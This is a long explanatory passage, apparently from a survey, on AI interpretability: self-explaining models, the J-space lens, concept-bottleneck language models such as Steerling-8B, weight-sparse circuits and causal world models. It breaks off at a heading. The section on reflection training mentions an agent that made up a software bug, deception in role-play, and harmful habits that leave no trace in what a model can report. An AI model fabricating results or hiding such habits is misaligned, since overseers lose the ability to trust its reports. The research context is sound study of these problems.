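Developers can also train a model to make outside explanations of it easier to check. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) suggest this in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* as a way out of the dispute over post-hoc and built-in methods. In their view, neither approach has had many successes. Post-hoc methods have no control over the model, which makes faithful explanations very hard to achieve. Models designed to be interpretable usually have only one readable part. Neural module networks, for example, answer a question by running a readable program such as "find, filter, take the largest number", but each step is a black box.

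They describe three newer directions: designing models so that faithfulness is easy to measure, optimising models so that explanations of them become faithful, and having models produce an explanation with each prediction.

The first direction addresses the problem of missing inputs. An ordinary network may react to a blank patch in a picture rather than to the loss of what the patch covers. If developers blank out random parts of the pictures during training, the network learns to cope with gaps, and removing part of a picture becomes a much more informative check on an explanation. Engineers can then try several explanation tools and keep whichever one best predicts the effects of removing parts, even if nobody understands the network's inner workings.

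This training makes errors in explanations easier to detect but does not improve the explanations. It also allows checks only with the kind of change that the training covered. A robot that copes with blank patches may still react unpredictably when an engineer edits its activations. Both older camps have taken faithfulness for granted, and Madsen and colleagues warn researchers not to do the same in any of the new directions.

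### Training a copy to explain the original

If experiments can check an explanation, developers can also use their results as training data. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fixed one language model as the target and trained other models, including a copy of the target, to answer questions about it. The training minimised

L = −E[log p(E = T(M, q) | q)]

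where the outer E stands for an average over questions, M is the target, q a question about it, and T(M, q) the answer that an interpretability method or an experiment gives. The trained model, called the explainer, learns to give a high probability p to that answer.

Two kinds of question concerned the results of interventions. In one, the researchers replaced some of the target's activations with activations from another sentence, and the explainer had to predict what the target would now output. In the other, the explainer had to predict whether removing a hint would change the target's answer, and if so, to what. It scored a point only if it got both the change and the new output right.

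| Model that explains Qwen3-8B | Replaced activations | Removed hints |
|---|---|---|
| A trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with the same training | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without the training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted that the hint mattered in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the examples so that it mattered in about half. Training greatly changed its predictions. Such predictions also fit the definition of a faithful explanation fairly directly, because they describe what happens when someone changes the cited factor.

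The comparison with Llama tests whether a model has "privileged access" to its own workings, or whether any capable model could learn the same facts from outside. The copy's advantage supports privileged access, but a third task suggests that similarity to the target is what matters. In this task, the explainer was given a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and described what kind of text activates it. On a scale of 0 to 100, the target's own copy scored 76.2, no better than the previous version of the model, Llama-3-8B (77.0), or a version tuned to follow instructions (77.1). Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and looking up the most similar direction in the training data scored 58.5.

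Similarity may also explain part of the success with hints. A copy of Qwen has roughly the same knowledge as Qwen, so it could accurately predict how Qwen would answer if the hint were removed, without inspecting the original computation.

The quality of the training answers also matters. The outcome of an intervention is a fact about the target, but the descriptions of directions came from sparse autoencoders and automatic labelling, so a model trained on them may learn to repeat those tools' mistakes. Li and colleagues accept that in high-stakes cases someone must still check a model's self-descriptions against experiments on its internals.

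### What a model is able to say

Training can only help a model report what it can put into words, and recent work suggests that this is a small part of what it represents. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a tool they call the Jacobian lens. It measures how a slight change to the activations at one layer affects what the model will say, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ they compute

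J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and position t in the text, h_final,t′ the list at the last layer, and t′ the same position or any later one. The average runs over positions and a thousand prompts, so that it reflects what an activation generally disposes the model to say and not its effect in one sentence. Passing the result through the model's normal output step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. Each token thereby acquires a direction in the activations, and combinations of a few such directions, usually no more than 25, make up what the researchers call the J-space.

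The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, without mentioning a spider. But the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, and when the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

This could simply mean that the J-space is one of several places where the model represents a spider. The researchers therefore built representations of concepts without using the lens and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part held only about 7% of the variation in one experiment and 10–15% in the other, but produced most of the effect.

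| Part exchanged | New concept enters the model's five likeliest outputs | Answer to a two-step question changes to match |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |
| Outside, with the J-space held fixed | no effect | 6% |

The first result is less surprising than the second, because the researchers chose these directions for their effect on words. The method did not ensure that the model would also reason with them. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind group that studies the internals of language models, has independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

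The model does many tasks without using the J-space. Researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. A model in this state would give a sincere but mistaken account of its own writing, much as people do when they confabulate.

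Another experiment used a passage with lines of equal width. The model can break lines at about the right place, which requires it to keep track of their length, but no numbers appear in the J-space while it does so. When someone asks how long a line is, numbers do appear there, and the model answers 46. Changing those numbers changed the answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks. The question had created a second representation of the length, and the model based its report on that one. Even a correct report may therefore come from a representation that had no part in the behaviour.

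Written reasoning can partly compensate for this. When the researchers suppressed the most active J-space directions, the model did much worse on school mathematics problems if it had to answer directly than if it could write out the steps. The model apparently used the text to store intermediate results that it would otherwise have had to hold in the J-space, so the text helped it solve the problems and was not just an explanation for the reader.

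The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. Much of the rest concerns grammar and bookkeeping, so the figure doesn't mean that 90% of the reasons for an answer are inaccessible to the model. The lens also misses concepts that have no single-token name. It gives an unordered list of words, so it might show "child" and "van" without showing which of two children went behind the van. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful habit could become automatic enough to leave no trace in the J-space.

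### Finding representations or creating them

The same paper describes a training method that shows reporting and behaviour can be closely connected. The researchers interrupted records of Claude Haiku 4.5's tasks, added a request to reflect, and trained the model to respond with ethical reflections. They did not train it on how to do the tasks. In one test, which included no request to reflect, the model had to summarise a session in which an agent had made up a software bug. On a scale where 1 means presenting the bug as real, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07.

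After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" were more active in the J-space while the model read the task. When the researchers removed the directions for these words, the score rose to 0.22, but removing them from the original model changed nothing. Learning to say certain things had given the model representations that it then acted on. On a second test, which measured deception in role-play, removing the directions undid only part of the improvement.

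Training a model to explain itself can reveal existing representations or create new ones, depending on which model the training changes. Li and colleagues did not change the target model. Their explainer learned a new skill, but anything it correctly reports about the target was already there. The method is therefore post-hoc, even though it involves a lot of training. If developers deploy the trained copy instead of the original, its explanations describe a model no longer in use, and someone has to check whether they also hold for the copy.

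Causal self-talk, by contrast, builds interpretability in through the training objective and one extra connection. The agents had to remember where the ducks were to earn their reward, so the self-talk training didn't create that belief. It created the link between the message and the agent's actions, which makes the message faithful. Reflection training also changes what the model will do, although it was meant to improve the model's conduct rather than explain it.

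An engineer can find out which has happened by applying the same probe or lens before and after the training, and intervening on whatever it finds. Suppose the delivery robot's old network stopped representing the child as soon as she was hidden, and the robot stopped only because small figures near vans had usually been followed by braking. Training it to report hidden children might teach it to keep representing them. When it next stops and reports a child behind the van, the report could be faithful, but it would still be the wrong explanation for a stop last week, before the training.

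## How is interpretability trained into a model, and what does it cost?

A robot that has learned to report on itself still makes its decisions in a network that nobody can understand. Its developers could instead constrain the network so that its decisions pass through parts that people understand. The usual objection is that this restriction makes a model less accurate.

### Accuracy on tables and on raw data

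In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018; journal version 2019) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She had helped predict failures in New York City's electricity grid from repair tickets, inspection reports and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But because the team could read its models, it found problems in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

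Another of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether the police will arrest someone again after release. It uses more than 130 factors, yet three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest equally well. The long form also makes mistakes more likely. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error.

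COMPAS's formula is secret, so outsiders can only approximate it. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model that relied on race, and accused COMPAS of relying on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which correlate with race. Anyone could check whether the three rules depend on race by reading them.

These examples come from tables whose columns, such as age, already mean something, and Rudin's claim of roughly equal accuracy mainly concerns such data. For computer vision, she accepts that deep learning performs much better and claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, shares Rudin's objections to post-hoc explanation but points out that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. To build an interpretable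 model for pictures or text, developers first need to turn the raw input into something like the meaningful columns of a table.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck does this with two functions,

ĉ = φ(x) and ŷ = ψ(ĉ)

where x is the input, ĉ a list of scores for named concepts, and ŷ the prediction. The second function can be a weighted sum that a person can check. Each training example needs two kinds of label, the right answer y and the right concepts c, so there are two losses:

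L = L_prediction(ŷ, y) + λ L_concept(ĉ, c)

The first loss rewards accurate predictions, the second ties each score to its name, and λ sets the balance.

A score can be only loosely tied to its concept. Suppose there is a child behind the van, so the label for that concept is 1. The robot's network might output 0.90 on a dry road and 0.95 on a wet one. The concept loss is only slightly different for the two scores (−log 0.90 is 0.11 and −log 0.95 is 0.05). But if the robot should brake earlier in the wet, the second function can use the difference, and the score then carries information about the road as well as the child. Researchers call this leakage. An engineer who changes the score from 0.95 to 0.90 can correctly predict how the braking will change, but she would be wrong to conclude that the robot had braked earlier because it was surer of the child.

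One remedy is to train the two functions separately, an approach that *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* credits to Koh and others' concept bottlenecks of 2020. The second function then learns from the true concept labels, which are always 0 or 1 and so can't carry hidden information. But the robot then can't learn to brake earlier on a wet road unless "wet road" is on the list of concepts. Later designs added a set of unnamed concepts to hold whatever the list leaves out.

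### Guide Labs' five conditions

Guide Labs, the company behind that paper, applied the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The figures below come from the company's own tests, and it has a commercial interest in the results because it offers the model through a product called Clarity. It has also released the model, so other researchers can run their own tests.

The paper calls a model inherently interpretable, for a given kind of explanation, if training ensures five things. Two are its tests of a faithful explanation: agreement (the explanation predicts the effects of interventions) and validity (training has prepared the model for them). The other three are:

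- Nativeness: the concepts that the explanation cites take part in computing the output.
- Interpretation: each concept's name and description match what the concept encodes.
- Coverage: the concepts account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the remainder.

Leakage violates the interpretation condition, but nativeness, agreement and validity can still hold. In the paper's example, a concept named "sports" also encodes gender. Editing the concept has exactly the predicted effect, but part of that effect is due to gender, which the name doesn't indicate.

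Steerling meets the validity condition for its input words because it learned to fill in hidden words, whereas most language models learn to predict the next word.

### A library of names

The company needed a list of concepts before it could train the model to use them. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had another language model tag them, which produced 14 million different tags. It then grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", and discarded incoherent groups. The language model named the remaining groups, and the company merged near-duplicates, leaving about 33,700 concepts.

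A smaller network learned to assign these concepts and labelled a further 1.5 trillion tokens. Its labels were noisier than the originals. When a language model rated how relevant the concepts were to their passages on a scale of 1 to 5, concepts from the original tags averaged 3.50 and those assigned by the smaller network averaged 2.94. Steerling learned from the smaller network's labels.

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless group, so Guide Labs also tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, it listed the words that were unusually common in the matching passages and asked nine people whether the words suggested a single concept. They recognised one in 55% of responses, were unsure in 27%, and found the words incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written them. The library's names averaged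 3.98 out of 5, and names other participants had written averaged 3.50. Names taken from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them.

The study covered few concepts, but it is decent evidence that the library's names suit the text they label. The words came from labelled passages and not from the model, so the study is not evidence about how Steerling uses the concepts. A well-named concept could still leak inside the network.

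### Splitting an output score

At each position in a text, a language model produces a list of numbers h, and uses it to compute a score for every token it might write. Steerling divides h into three parts:

h = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Here kᵢ is the strength of named concept i, and Kᵢ is the direction that represents it. The second sum does the same for about 100,000 unnamed concepts, and ε is the residual, whatever remains. The score for token y comes from multiplying h by that token's own list of weights W_y, so it divides in the same way:

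ℓ_y = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Suppose the model is writing about digitalis and the token is "heart". To keep the example small, say that only three concepts are active, all of them named. "Cardiology" contributes 1.2, "drug dosage" 0.5 and "garden plants" −0.3, and the residual contributes 0.6. The score is

1.2 + 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.0

If an engineer removes "cardiology" and leaves everything else in place, the score for "heart" will be exactly the 0.8 that the explanation predicts. The odds of "heart" relative to a word whose score stays the same fall by a factor of e^1.2, or about 3.3.

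The parts always add up exactly to h because the residual is defined as whatever is left after subtracting the concepts. They would add up even if the concepts were meaningless, and the same subtraction works on an ordinary language model with any list of directions. The engineer's edit also works only if she holds the residual at its old value, because a recomputed residual would absorb the change.

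What gives the sum meaning is the training. Guide Labs randomly switched off parts of the residual so that the model couldn't rely on it too heavily. Other losses trained the unnamed concepts to fill the gap left by the named ones and discouraged the two groups from overlapping. The concept loss had to work with labels that say only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage. Steerling therefore combines its scores kₜ for the individual tokens into the probability that at least one of them expresses the concept:

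k_passage = 1 − Πₜ(1 − kₜ)

Token scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64.

The paper measures coverage as the share of the score that comes from concepts. In the digitalis example, that is 1.4 out of 2.0, or 70%. For Steerling it averaged 87.6%, and 89.3% after the company trained the model to follow instructions. But this measure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so the share people can read by name is smaller. Finding out what an unnamed concept means requires investigating it after training, much like a feature from a sparse autoencoder. The list of concepts for a single token can also be long, with up to 32 named and 128 unnamed. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven things at once.

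Leakage also remains possible. Early in training, Guide Labs always replaced Steerling's predicted concepts with the true labels before computing the output, which left little room for extra information. It gradually stopped doing this because true labels aren't available when the model is in use. The paper's four measures of interpretability cover whether the model detects the right concepts, whether named and unnamed concepts overlap, how much of the output they account for, and whether each named concept promotes suitable words. None directly tests whether a concept's strength also carries information that its name doesn't describe.

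An early failure at Guide Labs shows why validity is a separate condition from nativeness. Researchers there tried to push the model towards a topic by adding that concept's direction inside the network. The topic appeared more strongly than when they asked for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale of 0 to 2), but writing quality fell from 1.59 to 0.97. Roughly a third of the concepts, mainly less frequent ones, never became active however hard the researchers pushed. The concepts were part of the model's computation, but its training had not included such edits. Including these edits in a second stage of training raised the topic score to 1.25 and the quality score to 1.06.

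### The price of Steerling's concepts

To measure the cost, Guide Labs trained two kinds of small language model, one that predicts the next word and one that fills in hidden words, each with and without the concepts. The amount of computation, C, varied about a thousandfold. The researchers found the lowest loss for each budget and fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^α

A more negative α means the loss falls faster as computation grows. Adding concepts changed α from −0.060 to −0.070 for next-word models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for the others. The paper describes this as a small, fixed offset for each kind of model rather than a penalty that grows with scale.

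The curves support a more modest claim, that the performance penalty did not grow over the range tested. Part of the improvement comes from the size of the concept library. The concept parts make up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling, so they put the smallest models at a greater disadvantage. The paper acknowledges this bias. A second formula estimated the loss that would remain with unlimited computation at 1.19 for next-word models with concepts and 1.86 for those without. Taken literally, this means that restricting a model would eventually make it better at predicting text, which is hard to believe. The margin of error is also wide, from about 0.49 to 1.59 for the models with concepts.

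The same kind of formula predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. This forecast was fairly good for a much larger model, but it doesn't show how well an otherwise identical model without concepts would have done. The paper instead compares Steerling with other companies' models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The table gives average benchmark scores in per cent.

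| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, the other models average 57.8 and Steerling is about 11% behind, though the paper puts this gap at about 10%. After instruction training, they average 45.4 and Steerling is about 26% behind. The other models came out between 2023 and early 2025, and newer models of this size are stronger. But concepts may not account for much of the gap. Steerling's first stage of training used too little mathematics and code and hid too many words at a time, and a later stage only partly corrected these mistakes.

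In a smaller experiment, Guide Labs removed the residual, so that everything had to pass through the concepts. The model's abilities suffered enough that the company restored the residual. The small performance loss discussed above therefore applies to a model that can still bypass its concepts for part of its computation.

The paper also reports that all four measures of interpretability improved with more computation in the small models. But during Steerling's own training, the score for overlap between named and unnamed concepts, where lower is better, fell from 1.9 after the first stage to 1.5 after the second, then rose to 2.9 after instruction training, which produced the version that people would chat with.

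### Fewer connections

OpenAI tried a design that needs no list of names. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero at every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

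The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations. For each task, it searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task with the rest of the network held at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit that closes quoted text with the right quotation mark needs only nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later component copies the type to the end of the text.

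Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. In simplified form, two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would miss the nesting in long lists, and it did, even with the whole network running. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting a mistake nobody had noticed is much better evidence for an explanation than a clear diagram of the circuit.

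The other circuits may be less trustworthy. A February 2026 replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not reflect the models' true computations. This can happen because the search accepts any small set of parts that works while everything else is frozen, and those parts may work differently when the rest is active. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

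In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models do better on both counts, but Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found it hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. In a post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team calls interpretable pretraining a downside worth accepting because it makes the circuits so clean. The team would also like to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones, by training a translator between the two sets of activations. Results so far are preliminary, but if this works, a model with built-in interpretability would become a tool for post-hoc explanation.

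### Taking the decision away from the language model

Leonelli's June 2026 proposal would leave the language model unreadable but rely on it for less, moving the decision to a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of named variables, with arrows showing the dependencies between them and a probability for each combination of values. For a state benefits claim, the variables might be employment, income, residence and past contributions, all leading to eligibility.

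In his hypothetical case, the language model reports from an applicant's file that she is unemployed, but also finds vague signs of regular income. The Bayesian network flags the conflict and has the language model check evidence such as bank statements. The language model then reports no income, and the network computes an 87% probability that she is eligible. An applicant who disagreed with the result could challenge a specific entry, such as her record of contributions.

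Leonelli wants the network to treat the language model's reading as evidence and not as fact:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the network gives an unemployed applicant a 20% chance of regular income, or odds of 1 to 4, and the language model's reading is three times as likely if she has such income as if she doesn't. The odds become 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. Treating the reading as fact would make the probability 100%. But nobody yet knows how to get that factor of three from a language model's output, which Leonelli lists among several unsolved problems. He presents a research direction rather than a finished system, so there is no accuracy to compare.

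Experts have to write the diagram, agree on it, and revise it when the law changes. If the diagram contained a wrong rule, it would produce orderly but wrong explanations, and Leonelli warns that officials might trust them more because of their structure. The language model can also misread the file, in which case the network's reasoning is correct but based on false information.

### Topics, objects, causes and goals

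The critics of post-hoc explanation wanted systems that represent objects, causes and goals, but Steerling mostly represents topics. Its success is evidence that developers can build chosen content into a model's computation with apparently modest drawbacks, but not that they can do so for objects, causes and goals.

The label "missing pet" could be active throughout a story about two lost dogs without distinguishing the dog that came home from the one that didn't. Object slots would at least represent each dog separately. Likewise, a contribution of 1.2 from "cardiology" helps explain why the model favoured the word "heart", but not what digitalis does to a heart. The library also includes eight labels that Guide Labs calls relevant to alignment, but they describe passages of text, and a model can recognise a passage about deception without aiming to deceive.

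OpenAI's sparse models come a little closer to tracking individuals. One circuit determines whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. It copies the variable's name to where the program creates the set, and later uses the name to look up the type. This keeps a property attached to the right variable, and no designer had to list it in advance. However, the variable's name stays in the text, while the child behind the van disappears from the camera's view. Finding circuits for goals is further off. In a comment on Leo Gao's forum post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the goals and principles behind important decisions, which presumably involve many more parts than the circuit for quotation marks.

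Leonelli's diagram can show causes, but the experts have to supply them. Some of its arrows are true by law, because the statute makes eligibility depend on contributions. The arrow from employment to income is a claim about how people live, and the experts could be wrong about it.

Guide Labs doesn't claim people can understand the whole model, down to every neuron and attention head. Steerling's concepts enter only at the last step, after an ordinary large network has produced h. The sum can show that "cardiology" added 1.2 to the score for "heart". An engineer would still need methods such as circuit analysis to find out why that network made "cardiology" so active.

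## Do models with explicit world models explain their behaviour better?

Steerling's concepts describe the topic of a passage, but a delivery robot has to predict what will happen in the street. An explicit world model makes that prediction in a separate part of the system, so engineers know where to look for it. They may still be unable to interpret the prediction, and the robot may choose its actions without using it.

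### What each design makes explicit

The world model in DreamerV3, the agent that researchers compared with children, runs on a memory and a code. At each moment t, it updates the memory h from the previous memory, the previous code z and the previous action a:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

An encoder computes the new code zₜ from this memory and the camera picture. A second network predicts the same code from the memory alone, so the agent can run the model forward without a camera. Other networks predict the reward and turn codes back into pictures. Engineers know which part makes the predictions, but the codes are lists of numbers whose meaning nobody specified, and the design doesn't require any of them to represent a child.

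Yann LeCun's 2022 proposal separates predictions from goals. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the results, and a cost module scores them. The actor then adjusts the sequence to lower the cost. Designers hard-code part of the cost, such as a penalty for collisions, while a trained critic estimates future costs. The critic could still learn to value the wrong thing, as the CoinRun agent's critic did.

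*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, by Avinash Kori and Fabrizio Russo, also specifies what the state of the world should consist of. Its example is a robot at a table with a red block, a blue block and a goal region. One part of the model turns a picture of the scene into a list of entities and then into a grid. The diagonal cells hold each entity's own properties, such as position and colour, and the other cells hold relations between entities, such as the red block leaning on the blue one. Other parts predict how an action changes the grid, turn the new grid into a picture, and score the outcome. A delivery robot's grid could have one cell for the child's position and another for the fact that she is behind the van. Kori and Russo define these parts but leave practical algorithms and experiments to future work.

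Noumenal Labs wants to build machine intelligence from simple physical models of objects, combined as needed, instead of artificial neurons. In the company's white paper, *How To Build A Brain*, Ramstead, Pattisapu and colleagues (2025) argue that brains evolved to represent a world of interacting objects, so a machine with the same building blocks could explain itself in terms that are both accurate and familiar. The terms would plausibly be familiar, but their accuracy would depend on how well such models describe complex scenes such as a busy street.

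Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in 2025, separates explanations from goals more completely. One part would generate theories that explain the system's observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals of its own. It could estimate how likely a robot is to hit someone if it keeps driving, but a person or another system would have to decide how much risk to accept. An explanation of why the robot stopped would have to include both the estimate and that decision.

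### Tracing an action to its reward

If a world model predicts no collision after braking, a bystander still doesn't know how braking prevents one. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, designed a world model that can show the connection. They first list the variables that describe the agent's situation, its actions and its rewards. Their system then works from recordings of the agent's behaviour:

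1. It tests which variables influence which. A variable u influences the next value of v if u still improves the prediction of v when all the other variables are known, that is, if P(v | u, others) ≠ P(v | others).
2. It trains a small network to predict each variable from its causes alone. The network weights the causes according to the action, and the explanation ignores causes with low weights.
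3. It simulates the next few moments, with the agent's policy choosing the later actions.
4. It draws the causal arrows from each moment to the next and keeps the paths that lead from the action to a reward.

Yu and colleagues tried this on Build-Marine, a small game within StarCraft II in which the player has 15 minutes to produce as many marines (soldiers) as possible. The system explained why the agent built supply depots. A player needs a depot before building barracks, which produce marines, and the number of depots limits the number of marines. Each marine earns a reward.

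The first step is important. In an artificial environment with misleading correlations, the full method identified 99.3% of the causal dependencies correctly, compared with 90.0% for a version that used only the weights. In Build-Marine, one of the explanations produced without the first step was that the number of depots grows naturally with time.

Even the full method missed an arrow that any human player would draw, from the number of workers to the amount of money. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent not trying often enough to build more workers during exploration. The resulting explanation is wrong about the game, but it may reveal something true about the agent, which used this model to help learn its policy.

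In their four test environments, agents trained with the causal model did about as well as agents trained with ordinary, densely connected world models. However, a model with fewer arrows is easier to read but less accurate, and people have to supply the variables. The researchers reduced the hundreds of variables in the original Build-Marine interface to six, and much of the explanation's clarity comes from that choice.

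An explicit causal world model can also be built after training to explain an agent's behaviour. For Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, Yu and colleagues fitted one to 150,000 recorded steps of a trained agent. The model traced the engines' effect on the craft's speed and rotation, then on its angle and distance from the target. The model included no causes for whether the craft came to rest, and Yu and colleagues conclude that coming to rest was not an important consideration for the agent. That conclusion is too strong, because they also say that the recordings gave too little opportunity to discover those causes.

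### The robot's choice

Suppose the delivery robot's causal world model has variables for the robot's speed, its distance from the front of the van, the child's position and collisions. The robot loses 100 points for a collision and 1 point for each second of waiting. The model has learned that braking affects speed, speed affects distance, and distance and the child's position together affect collisions.

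The system simulates both actions. If the robot drives on, the model predicts an 8% chance of hitting the child, which gives an expected penalty of 0.08 × 100 = 8. If it brakes, it waits three seconds, which gives a penalty of 3. The explanation is that braking slows the robot, which keeps it behind the front of the van and avoids a possible collision with the child, but adds a three-second wait.

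This explanation covers the child, the causes and the goal. If the planner always chooses the action with the lower expected penalty, we can also derive precise predictions from it. The robot should drive on if an engineer removes the child from the state, because driving then carries no penalty. It should also drive on if the predicted chance of hitting her falls below 3%.

The agents that Yu and colleagues trained instead choose actions with a policy, a separate neural network that learns from practice data generated by the world model. A robot with such a policy might brake beside every parked van, even when its world model estimates the risk at 1%. XPLAIN's causal facts played a similar role to the world model's, but XPLAIN recorded its reasons, while training a policy leaves no such record.

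Yu and colleagues argue that explanations are more faithful to an agent's intention if the same model is used to train and explain the agent. Sharing a model connects the explanation to the agent's history. But to establish that the explanation describes the present choice, engineers would still have to change the predicted risk and see whether the robot changes its action.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and classifies readable policies separately from readable descriptions of the environment. Designers can provide one without the other. For example, a robot may have a clear model of the street but an opaque policy, and a short list of driving rules can be readable without predicting anything.

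### What the agent expected to see

People often ask why an agent didn't take a different action. A world model can predict what that action would have led to, but the person asking may already know. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) instead generate a picture of how the world would have had to be for the agent to choose that action.

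One extension of DreamerV3 adds a reverse world model. The usual forward model learns P(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. The reverse model learns P(s | s′, a), the probability of the earlier state given the next state and the action. It trains on the same recordings in reverse order, without the rewards. To get an explanation, the user names the action they expected the agent to take. The forward model predicts the state that would have followed, and the reverse model uses that prediction to infer a state that could have come before it. A decoder turns this earlier state into a picture.

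It may not be obvious why this says anything about the agent's preferences, since the formula contains no policy. The policy enters through the recordings. By Bayes' rule,

P(s | s′, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) · π(a | s) · ρ(s)

where π(a | s) is how often the agent took action a in state s, and ρ(s) is how often that state occurred. The reverse model therefore favours states in which the agent did choose the action. But it also favours common states, so the picture may show a typical scene from training when a much smaller change would have been enough to alter the choice. An engineer can check the picture by putting the agent in that state and seeing what it does.

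The delivery robot is an awkward case for this method. If the bystander asks why it didn't drive on, the reverse model might produce a picture of a parked van and an empty pavement, which is also what the camera shows, because the child is hidden behind the van. The difference is in the robot's memory, which the picture doesn't show. The bystander would see the difference only if the system worked back to the moment before the child went behind the van.

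Singh and colleagues tested their pictures on 70 people recruited online. Participants watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee by a fictional recipe, with ingredients such as lava. In each of four scenarios, something in the robot's surroundings had changed since its training. Participants chose one of four objects and one of four phrases to say what had changed, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the robot's progress, and 37 participants also saw a generated picture with each snapshot, showing what the robot had expected.

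| Change in the surroundings | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object missing | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Essential object in a new place | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Essential object missing | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The differences were statistically significant in every scenario. People who saw the generated pictures also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and took about as long as the others.

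This is good evidence that the pictures helped people diagnose these failures, but much weaker evidence for explicit world models in general. The researchers deliberately overfitted the agents to unchanging surroundings, so that small changes would make them fail. The generated pictures could then help people spot what had changed, and an ordinary picture of the training layout might have helped as much. The other group received no alternative explanation, such as a heat map, so the study can't establish whether a world model explains an agent better than a post-hoc method.

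The reverse model also plays no part in the agent's choices. The agent doesn't have built-in interpretability by Gao and colleagues' test, because engineers could delete the reverse model without affecting the agent's behaviour. Singh and colleagues do give a reason to train the two together. Both learn from the same experience, so the reverse model can reflect expectations that would be hard for an outside explainer to estimate. But that experience has gaps, so the reverse model is less reliable for situations the agent rarely met.

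### Imagined futures

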